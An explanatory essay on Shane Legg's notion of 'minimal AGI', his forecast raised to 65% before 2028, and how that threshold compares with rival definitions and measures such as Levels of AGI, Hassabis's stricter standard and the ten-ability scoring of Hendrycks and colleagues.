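# Minimal artificial general intelligence: what counts as reaching it, and how to assess forecasts of its early arrival

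## What minimal AGI means and where the forecast came from

Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses "minimal artificial general intelligence" (minimal AGI) to mean an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. AGI alone is an older, looser term for AI with broad, human-like cognitive ability, and researchers disagree about where its threshold lies.

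On 25 November 2026, Legg posted that minimal AGI before 2028 was over 50% likely, then added, "ATM, I'd estimate 65%". His estimate had been 50% for years. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that the probability of AGI before 2028 had risen from 50% to 65%, but left out the word "minimal". A reader who takes AGI to mean a machine equal to the best human scientists would misread Legg's forecast, because he expects such a machine several years later.

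### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Legg and his colleagues later arrived at the phrase without knowing of the article. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. The book was published under that title in 2005.

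Legg meant "AGI" to name a field of study. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he explains that he wanted a name for the old ambition of building a machine that could learn, reason, write poetry and do mathematics. At the time, a typical AI program only played poker or turned text into speech. People online then began to ask when AGI would arrive, using the term for a kind of machine, though nobody had specified what the machine had to be able to do. Legg says that perhaps he should have defined it at the start. Goertzel points out that the word "general" is itself a difficulty, because no real intelligence is completely general. Generality comes in degrees, so somebody has to say how much is enough.

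People define AGI in incompatible ways. Some define it by its effects, such as faster economic growth, while Legg defines it by what the machine can do. He told Fry that when one person expects AGI in three years and another in fifteen or twenty, he often learns from talking to them that they are using different definitions. Sometimes he agrees with them about what will happen and disagrees only about what to call AGI.

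### Legg's scale from minimal AGI to superintelligence

Legg sets the bar for minimal AGI at what a typical person can do. A lower bar would admit an AI that still fails at things we expect of almost anyone, and a much higher one would exclude many people we consider generally intelligent. A minimal AGI must therefore handle a wide range of tasks, but it need not perform at the level of Mozart or Einstein. Legg accepts that such an AI would not necessarily revolutionise the world. He values the threshold because it marks the point in history at which machine intelligence belongs in a similar category to ours.

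Legg uses "full AGI" to mean an AI that covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new physical theories and composing great symphonies. He distinguishes it from minimal AGI because a method that yields typical performance does not necessarily yield exceptional performance. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a news report on the Fry interview, gives his estimate that full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years. By that estimate, if minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, full AGI would come between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

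Artificial superintelligence is the level above both, a system with the generality of an AGI whose abilities go far beyond what humans can reach. Legg admits that every definition of it he has tried has had significant problems. He expects it on physical grounds. The brain runs on about 20 watts, its cells signal at a few hundred hertz at most, and the signals travel at about 30 metres per second. A data centre can draw 200 megawatts and run its channels at ten billion hertz, with signals moving at the speed of light. These comparisons support the view that human intelligence is not an upper limit, but they don't show when machines will exceed it, because speed and energy help only a system that already has the right algorithms.

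Progress along the scale is hard to judge because current AI is very strong in some abilities but weak in others that people find easy. In December 2025, Legg's examples of strengths included command of some 150 languages and general knowledge detailed enough to cover the suburb where he grew up in small-town New Zealand. The weaknesses he listed included visual reasoning and continual learning, the way a person gradually picks up new skills in the first months of a job. He said models were unreliable at judging which of two cars at different distances was really bigger, and miscounted the lines meeting at a point in a network diagram. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing these weaknesses, but expected some to require new algorithms and architectures and others to require particular kinds of training data.

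### What a forecast such as "65% before 2028" asserts

If a forecaster gives a 65% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events and judges well, about 65 of them will happen. A single outcome therefore proves little about the forecaster's judgment. Legg gave a 35% chance that 2028 would begin without minimal AGI, so that outcome would not by itself show that his forecast was wrong. He made the same point about his earlier 50% forecast in October 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He imagined answering "Come on, I said 50% chance" if someone told him in 2029 that he had been wrong.

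Forecasters often give a median date instead, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone who gives a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 has a median date earlier than 1 January 2028, but the figure alone doesn't show how much earlier. A median date also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Two people can share a median of 2028 even if one thinks minimal AGI could plausibly arrive as late as 2050 and the other has almost ruled that out.

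Neither number can be checked without resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the forecast came true. *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, a question on a prediction market (a site where people bet on future events), resolves as "yes" if, before 1 January 2028, someone creates and publicly announces a system that can theoretically perform any intellectual task a human can. That standard is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI, so a trader who puts the chance at 30% on that market may not disagree with Legg's 65%. In November 2025 a moderator added that the answer would follow a second question about the year of AGI's arrival.

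Claims about how close AI is to AGI usually cite benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They let researchers compare one model with another, or with people. Humanity's Last Exam, which Fry raised with Legg, consists of about 2,500 questions across the humanities and natural sciences. But a benchmark measures only the tasks in it. Legg complained to Patel in 2023 that existing benchmarks tested neither the understanding of streaming video nor episodic memory, the rapid learning of specific facts that lets a person recall tomorrow what someone told them today. The problem is worse for a system with a jagged profile, which can score highly on hard examination questions and still fail at something any adult can do. Legg's own proposed test would disqualify a system for one such failure.

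### The forecast from its beginnings to November 2026

Legg made his forecast before his career in AI research. He told TIME, for its 2023 profile of him, that he was working as a software engineer and had read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He told Patel that he made the forecast around 2001. He took from Kurzweil the premises that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. As they grow, an algorithm that makes good use of more computation and data becomes more valuable, so the incentive to find one grows too. Each better algorithm in turn makes the computation and data more valuable, which draws in further investment. Legg concluded from the trends that during the 2020s it should become possible to train models on much more data than a human experiences in a lifetime.

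Legg supposed that "big things" would start to happen once training data exceeded a human lifetime's worth, and that these would eventually unlock AGI. By 2023 he thought the first of these stages had come. His argument has held up well, but it only estimates when the ingredients of AGI would be available. The growth curves don't determine how long it would then take to reach AGI, so that part of the forecast rests on judgement.

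Legg first gave the forecast a spread of dates in December 2009, when he reviewed his predictions in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). For ten years he had been predicting "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. When he tried to quantify this belief, he found that 2025 was his mode (the single most likely year) and 2028 was his expected value (the probability-weighted average of all the years). He gave a 90% probability to the period from 2018 to 2036. He argued that computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He found neuroscience encouraging because the brain appeared to use a form of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) that computer scientists already understood. He considered the cortex the hard part, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce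 models able to fill its role.

Carl Shulman, commenting under the post, objected that the range was too narrow. He wrote that people of comparable ability and knowledge did not cluster around the same dates, so anyone with 90% confidence in an eighteen-year window needed to explain why they differed. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing power together, and that the few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he conceded that selection bias was quite likely. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher with expertise in both AI and neuroscience, as someone who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, adding that he expected little help for AGI from cognitive science. Shulman's objection was a good one, because agreement among people who share a method is weak support for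 the method.

Legg made two statements in 2011, and they do not quite match. In an interview on the discussion site LessWrong he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, with 10% by 2018 and 90% by 2050, on the assumption that no global catastrophe intervened. On 31 December he wrote on his blog that his forecast was unchanged: a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of later dates, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. For such a curve the median follows from the other two values, all counted in years from the same starting point:

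median = (mode × mean²)^(1/3)

If the curve starts at the beginning of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16, so the median is about 14.9 years away, near the end of 2026. That is close to 2028, but the same curve reaches 90% in about 2036, fourteen years before the date in the interview. Legg's central estimate has been much steadier than his view of how late AGI might come.

Most AI researchers dismissed the forecast for a long time. According to TIME, the doubters included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who abruptly changed their minds in 2023 and began to predict human-level AI within five to twenty years. Legg kept his estimate at 50%. In December 2025 he told Fry that minimal AGI could be one year away or five, "probably about two or so". In September 2026 CNA, citing a *Financial Times* interview, reported that he was still "comfortable" with 50%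 by 2028 and thought it premature to declare AGI achieved, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done. Ten weeks later he had raised his estimate to 65%.

| Date | What Legg was forecasting | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | "roughly human level AGI" | mode 2025, mean 2028 | *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* |
| 2011 (interview) | human-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2028 | TIME |
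| October 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 | Patel |
| December 2025 | minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | "minimal" AGI | 50% by 2028 | CNA |
| November 2026 | minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Legg's posts |

In the 2023 interview with Patel, Legg described AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, "possibly more". This is almost word for word his 2025 definition of minimal AGI, so the change of label does not matter. He may have meant the same threshold in his older statements, but the record does not establish this. The 2009 post does not define "roughly human level", and in the 2011 interview Legg called "human level" vague, since a machine would surely be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

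The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Legg's joke about being told in 2029 that he was wrong suggests he meant the end of the year, whereas "before 2028" can only mean before the year begins. If he originally meant the end of 2028, the forecast of November 2026 is bolder than the fifteen-point rise suggests.

Inc. Russia presents the revision alongside a run of scientific results from the second half of November, but does not quote Legg on his reasons. The most striking came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had prepared with Anthropic's model Claude. By 27 November the proof had passed a series of independent technical checks by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, but the Clay Mathematics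 Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised it. Such a result is most relevant to the top of Legg's scale. Minimal AGI depends on the ordinary tasks at which models were still failing, and a machine could help prove a famous conjecture and still be poor at learning a new job.

### Questions to settle before using the forecast

Anyone who wants to rely on the 65%, or to dispute it, has to answer several questions first:

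- Which people must the AI match, and at which tasks? "Typical" could refer to any adult or to someone trained for the work.
- When does the period end, and does the forecast still assume, as it did in 2011, that no catastrophe intervenes?
- Who decides whether minimal AGI has arrived, and on what evidence?
- Could it have arrived already, as some executives say of AGI?
- How have earlier forecasts of this kind turned out, including Legg's own shorter-range predictions?
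- How far should it count that Legg helped to found one of the companies trying to build AGI, and that he has held this view for a quarter of a century?
- What has happened to the particular weaknesses he listed in December 2025, and how quickly are the remaining ones shrinking?

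## Choosing whom the AI must match, and on which tasks

A definition of AGI based on task performance has to specify whom the machine must match, on which tasks and how reliably. Legg's definition leaves all of this partly open. Two people can accept it and still disagree about whether a particular system qualifies, because one is thinking of any adult answering everyday questions and the other of a trained employee doing a week's work. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote, discusses his definition alongside eight others and notes that it raises the questions "what tasks?" and "which people?"

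### Legg's test

In the Google DeepMind podcast of December 2025, Legg described how he would test whether an AI meets his definition. The AI must first match typical human performance on every task in a large set of cognitive tasks, possibly thousands. A team then gets a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't, using any method, including looking inside the system. Finding even one would show that the AI is not a minimal AGI. If the team finds none, Legg would accept that the AI is a minimal AGI for most practical purposes, because its remaining failures are so hard to find.

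The search matters more than the fixed list, because developers can prepare for a fixed list. Keeping the tasks secret from developers helps, as in the evaluation outlined in a University of Cambridge talk abstract, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, but a secret list still covers only what its designers thought of. A search team can adapt its tasks to the AI it is testing. If the AI is unreliable on one kind of diagram, the team can try twenty others.

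Legg says that failing any task disqualifies the AI. The sensible reading is that the AI fails a task if, over many attempts, it succeeds less often than people typically do. He can't mean that any wrong answer disqualifies it, because people make mistakes too. Suppose a careful adult has a 99% chance of getting each of 1,000 tasks right, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of getting them all right is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so nearly everyone would fail a test that allowed no mistakes.

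Even so, the AI would need much more uniform abilities than most people have. If "typical" means the median, half of all people fall short on any given task. If abilities at different tasks were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would reach the median on all of ten tasks. Real abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but with thousands of tasks it would probably still be tiny. Legg's typical person is therefore a composite of many people. Testers could lower the standard by setting each pass mark at a level that, say, nine in ten adults reach. Legg hasn't specified which standard he means, and the choice could easily change the date when minimal AGI is reached.

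Success rates also don't measure how bad the errors are. A clerk and an AI might each get 2% of invoices wrong, the clerk by mistyping a digit and the AI by inventing a supplier. Legg told Fry that he would recognise minimal AGI when the AI was "no longer failing in ways that we would find surprising" in a person. On that wording, bizarre errors count against the AI even if it makes fewer errors than we do.

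Legg would have the team look for tasks that "we believe" people can typically do. Such beliefs may be wrong, so testers could check them by giving each proposed task to a sample of adults under the same conditions. A harder problem is that a team with full access to the model's internals might compute a tiny change to a photograph that makes the AI mistake a cat for a lorry, though people wouldn't notice the change. People can typically recognise a cat, so the AI has failed under the test's wording. Someone who wants to know whether the AI can do a job would probably disregard that failure, but someone worried about sabotage shouldn't.

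The range of tasks matters as much as the pass mark. Much of what people do at work is messy, with unclear goals and other people involved. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The experiments it covers include a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A set of short exercises with known answers would not test this kind of work. But most adults have never run a café, and many would do it badly, so the fair comparison under Legg's bar is with a typical adult who gets the same job and the same time to learn it.

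### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues prefer a scale to a single threshold. Their framework, "Levels of AGI", grades how well a system performs compared with people and separately records whether it is narrow (built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks) or general (able to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). The examples show where they placed systems in 2023.

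| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculators | Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen | none |
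| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill, such as people who are literate and fluent in English for a task that involves writing in English. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so it may be far better at some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and any task that required factual accuracy. They therefore classed the chatbots as Emerging AGI. Mathematics has since become one of chatbots' strongest areas, so the 2023 classification is not a reliable guide to current models.

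The level closest to minimal AGI is Competent AGI, which Morris and colleagues consider probably the best match for Legg's definition and several others. The match is only approximate, because Competent AGI is compared with skilled adults and minimal AGI with people in general. These groups are almost the same for tasks that nearly every adult can do, such as following a conversation or judging which of two cars is bigger. But a typical adult can't do tax accounting, so a minimal AGI needn't either, whereas a system that is Competent at accounting must do it as well as the median accountant. Task coverage also differs, since a Competent AGI has to reach its standard only on most tasks, while a minimal AGI must do every task that people typically can. A system could therefore be a Competent AGI without being a minimal AGI, or the other way round.

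Morris and colleagues also decline to set the share of tasks that a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people are inconsistent too and we still call them generally intelligent. Legg's 2025 test is stricter, but their paper contains an early form of his rule. It says that a system can be shown not to be an AGI at a given level by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately.

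They leave two further questions open that could change a verdict. The first is whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory, so that a system that can't do them fails even if it does everything else well. The second is whether the people in the comparison may use tools. They point out that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who had no modern safety aids would be uninformative. For office work, an adult with a search engine and a spreadsheet is much harder to match than one with pencil and paper.

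### Degrees of generality

The division into narrow and general is coarse. A program that plays only Go and one that plays every board game both count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree and give it six levels:

- **G.0:** the system can't perform a task in any domain.
- **G.1:** it masters one task but can't transfer the ability even to closely related ones. AlphaGo is at this level.
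- **G.2:** it masters a closely related set of tasks, such as board games.
- **G.3:** it operates successfully in several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities. ChatGPT-3.5 is at this level.
- **G.4:** it operates successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** it can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks in all domains.

Minimal AGI falls between G.4 and G.5. It has to cover everything people can typically do, which is more than the majority of domains that G.4 requires, but it doesn't have to cover the rare achievements that G.5 includes.

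This scale can't replace a measure of performance. AlphaGo was far better at Go than ChatGPT-3.5 was at almost anything, yet it sits two levels lower. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs because of their generality. Morris and colleagues answered that a model that writes code or does mathematics but isn't reliably correct is not yet good enough. Whether a system covers "the majority" of domains also depends on whether language counts as one domain or many, and no natural division of human thought settles that.

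### Hassabis's higher bar

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind with Legg and now runs Google DeepMind, but he reserves the term AGI for something much harder to build. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes the definition Hassabis gave at Davos in January 2026. An AGI must exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can, "and I mean all". It must be able to come up with a breakthrough mathematical conjecture, not just solve one. It must also be able to devise a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity and found a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did. Hassabis also requires physical intelligence, and cites elite athletes as examples. He thought the systems of that time were nowhere near meeting this definition.

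Hassabis has a good argument for setting the bar there. The human brain is our one clear example of general intelligence, and brains with the same basic architecture as everyone else's produced relativity and *Don Giovanni*. A machine that can do ordinary work but could never do anything like that lacks something the brain has. Legg accepts much of this, which is why he has a separate category of full AGI, close to Hassabis's definition without the body. They seem to disagree mainly about which threshold should be called AGI. Google DeepMind's corporate definition doesn't settle which threshold to use. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, the company means a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which could describe a typical brain or the best ones.

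No individual meets Hassabis's standard, because nobody has been a great physicist, a great composer and an elite athlete. The standard describes what humanity as a whole can do. That is a coherent target for research, but a machine could fall well short of it and still do most office work.

The physical requirement alone could cause a long delay. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) proposes five levels for AI that acts in the physical world, from help with a limited set of elementary tasks to diverse, open-ended work at human-level proficiency. In May 2025, it placed the field between the first and second levels. Legg said in the Google DeepMind interview that even if AI's cognitive abilities developed quickly, he didn't expect robots to be able to work as plumbers in the short to medium term. So he could be right about minimal AGI arriving before 2028 even if AGI in Hassabis's sense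 were still years away. Like Legg, Morris and colleagues don't require physical ability for AGI, though they count it as adding to a system's generality.

Hassabis may not always apply the whole definition. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports him describing AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and proposing an "Einstein Test" for it. "A broad range" is weaker than "all", and cognition doesn't obviously include sport. This is a journalist's summary, so it doesn't prove that he changed his mind. But his forecasts have moved closer over the year, and anyone comparing them should check what each one was predicting. His list of unsolved problems is closer to Legg's definition than his own definition is. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists the problems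 as continuous learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. A system would need all four to do what typical people do, not only to produce a theory of physics.

### The dispute over moved goalposts

In 2023 Legg wrote on X that AGI was not too far off, and that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. Marcus accused him of lowering a standard that people in the field had accepted only eighteen months earlier. In 2022 Marcus had defined AGI as a flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He had asked Legg about the definition at the time and recalls no controversy.

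Marcus had also offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive, with five tasks to decide it: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. By his count, ordinary untrained people could do only three of these. He took this as evidence that AGI had never been only about beating ordinary people.

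Marcus argues mainly from what machines are for. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, so nobody would buy a calculator just because it was better at it than the average person. We expect it to be right every time. Marcus thinks an AGI should likewise do what people ask of it, decline what it can't do, and know the difference. Legg had already answered in the original post that some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it, and that this showed how much progress AI had made.

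Marcus is right that the wordings differ. "Reliability" appears in his definition but not in Legg's, and two of his five tasks are beyond most adults. His claim that there was an agreed standard is less convincing. A definition can go unchallenged because nobody yet needs it to decide anything, and Legg had called "human level" vague as early as 2011. Legg's side of the history isn't well documented either. Morris and colleagues trace the "typical" wording back to his early use of the term, but Legg coauthored that paper.

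Marcus also makes Legg's standard sound lower than it was. He paraphrases it as beating most untrained people most of the time, whereas Legg had written "virtually all" tasks. Most of the failures Marcus lists also count as failures by Legg's standard. Marcus doubted that the AI of 2023 could answer questions about a new film, summarise a text without inventing things, or stick to the rules of a game after modest instruction. Ordinary people can do all of these, so a team running Legg's test could have used any of them to disqualify the AI systems of 2023.

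Marcus's calculator argument sets a higher standard of reliability than his own definition, which only requires reliability comparable to a human's. The higher standard is reasonable for buying a tool, but if it were a condition of general intelligence, people wouldn't have general intelligence. I'd keep his requirement that a machine recognize when a task is beyond its ability. Most adults do this reasonably well, so it belongs in Legg's battery anyway. Morris and colleagues also want tests of whether a system knows when to ask for help.

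Both men have since raised their standards. Legg's 2023 standard was "virtually all" tasks, but in 2025 he proposed a test that an AI fails if it fails a single task. Marcus insisted in 2023 that he hadn't changed his criteria. In 2026 he wrote that he shares Hassabis's definition, which is stricter because an AI could be a competent cook and programmer without being Einstein.

### Whether "human-level" has a fixed reference point

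*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the more basic objection that a claim of performance "at the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point. People differ widely by culture, education and access to tools, and there is no standard mix of tasks or agreed way of combining abilities into one score. Even if researchers fixed a representative human, Majumdar argues, that person wouldn't be general in any formal sense, because human skills are adapted to a particular environment. Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a theoretical definition.

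In his framework, a claim of AGI has to take the form

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the agent, T is the family of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the measure of performance, and B is the budget of computing power, memory, training samples, time and tools. If someone leaves these out, the claim is undefined rather than false.

The objection is sound against a bare claim of human-level AI, but most of it doesn't apply to Legg's test. Legg specifies T, at least roughly, as the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and sets the pass mark at typical performance. His rule against exceptions also makes μ irrelevant, because an AI that passes every task in T passes under any mix of them. An average score does depend on the mix. Majumdar proves that, under certain conditions, a tiny change in the mix can make a system lose its AGI status by bringing in tasks on which its performance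 collapses, which are the tasks Legg's search team would be looking for.

T still needs a boundary. Testers could include a task if at least 80% of a random sample of adults in a named country can do it within an hour. The 80% threshold is arbitrary but usable, like the pass mark of a driving test. Lowering it to 50% would bring in more tasks and make the test harder. Majumdar's point that humans aren't formally general isn't an objection here, because Legg wanted only machines that are "general to the extent that people's intelligence is general".

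A more serious omission is that Legg doesn't specify how much time and computing power the AI may use, such as whether it may spend a week and use a data centre on a task that takes a person a minute. It is also unclear what the "agent" in his definition includes. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that people use the word for a system that only calls tools, one that independently pursues an objective in several steps, and one that adapts over time. A model without long-term memory might fail a task that the same model would pass if it could keep notes.

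Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly and completely. Such results concern procedures that must give the right answer for every possible program. They don't prevent testers from gathering strong evidence about one program, and Legg claims no more than that when he says "most practical purposes".

### One system under each standard

A hypothetical system matches typical adults on 95% of a battery of 2,000 everyday cognitive tasks. The 100 tasks it fails all involve learning on the job over several weeks. It equals the median practitioner on 70% of skilled tasks and reaches the 90th percentile on 40%. About once in 500 attempts, it makes a gross error that an adult would almost never make, such as inventing a customer. It has no body and has never originated a scientific theory.

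| Standard | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI, by Legg's 2025 test | no | it fails 100 typical tasks |
| AGI, in Legg's 2023 wording | arguable | 95% may or may not be "virtually all" |
| Competent AGI | yes, if "most tasks" means a simple majority | it equals the median skilled adult on 70% of skilled tasks |
| Expert AGI | no | it reaches the 90th percentile on only 40% |
| Levels of generality | G.4 | it covers a majority of domains, but not all tasks |
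| AGI, in Hassabis's Davos definition | no | it has no original theories and no body |
| AGI, in Marcus's 2022 definition | no | it makes gross errors and adapts poorly |
| AGI, in Majumdar's framework | undefined | nobody has specified the task mix or the budget |

The Competent verdict could easily change. The system would fail at that level too if the required share were 90%, or if learning new skills were compulsory. The 95% success rate depends on the mix of tasks. If half of an employer's work were the kind of learning the system can't do, the system would succeed only about 50% of the time.

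Suppose the developers fix the 100 failed tasks but not the gross errors. If we score each task by its success rate, the system may well pass the battery. But a search team that made 2,000 attempts would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one gross error, and Legg would presumably be surprised if a person invented a customer. Whether he would then call the system a minimal AGI depends on how he weighs rare errors, and he hasn't said. How he weighs them matters far more for his forecast than whether the system could have discovered relativity.

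## Measuring abilities, learning or economic output instead

Nobody can list every cognitive task that people can typically do, so the verdict of Legg's test depends on how long and how cleverly the team searches. Some researchers avoid this problem by measuring the mental abilities that people use across many tasks. François Chollet, an AI researcher, measures how efficiently a system learns tasks it has never seen. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that rival definitions of AGI measure different quantities, so better evidence about an AI won't necessarily bring them into agreement.

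### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence behind the definition. Marcus is also an author, although he endorsed Hassabis's far higher standard the following year.

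The definition needs a list of abilities, and psychologists already have one. They give many tests to large numbers of people and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who remember stories well also tend to remember lists well, a broader memory ability probably lies behind both. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory combines more than a century of this work into a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests now follow this structure.

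Hendrycks and colleagues score an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, to reward breadth. They divide each ability into narrower ones. Long-term memory storage, for example, consists of associative memory (4%), memory for meaning (3%) and verbatim memory (3%). A tester might show the AI a film and ask about its plot the following week, or mention an address in the morning and ask for it later in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues count a system that scores 100% as an AGI.

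| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023 model) | GPT-5 (2025 model) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
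| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for current AI. Anyone can score a newer model by hand on the tasks the framework describes, but two graders may reach different totals.

The best reason to test abilities separately is that a system can succeed at a complex task by using a strength to get around a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread the whole history of a project every time it answers, if its context window (the text it can take in at once) is large enough. This takes a lot of computation and stops working when the work builds up over days or weeks, so someone who had only seen the model do short tasks would expect AGI too soon.

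GPT-5's lowest scores also match the weaknesses Legg listed in December 2025, visual reasoning and continual learning. It got none of the possible 2% for visual reasoning and none of the possible 10% for storing new memories. The paper had come out two months earlier, so Legg's list may not be independent of it.

The main weakness of this approach is that its theory describes how abilities vary among people, and machines may vary differently. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, including calculus, but nothing for adaptation, which testers can measure with a card game. The player sorts cards by colour, shape or number, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to work out the rule. Few people who can do calculus would fail this game completely. Human abilities usually go together, so a psychologist can infer a good deal about a person from a few tests, but a grader can't do this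 with a machine and has to test many more abilities directly.

A score of 100% is also a demanding standard. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered every area in the tests, and that a college degree isn't enough. Many graduates, for example, have forgotten their calculus. An AI could therefore do everything that people typically can, which would make it a minimal AGI, and still score below 100%.

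### Adding, multiplying or taking the weakest

When graders add up the ten scores, a high score for mathematics makes up for a low one for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could score 90% in total and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and argues that an AI with no long-term memory isn't general, whatever its average. Fourati compares different ways of combining the scores by using the generalised mean:

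M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. When p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

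The table below applies four of these rules to GPT-5's scores, each given as a percentage of the maximum for that ability. The last column uses Fourati's thought experiment, in which long-term memory storage rises from 0% to 30% and nothing else changes.

| Rule | GPT-5's scores | The same, with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% |
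| Weakest ability | 0% | 30% |

One improvement in memory adds three points to the average and 54 to the geometric mean. Three points seems too few, because GPT-5 would be much more useful at work if it could remember even a third of what it was told. The 54-point gain is also hard to take at face value, because the geometric mean gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero before the improvement, even though GPT-5 was already far better.

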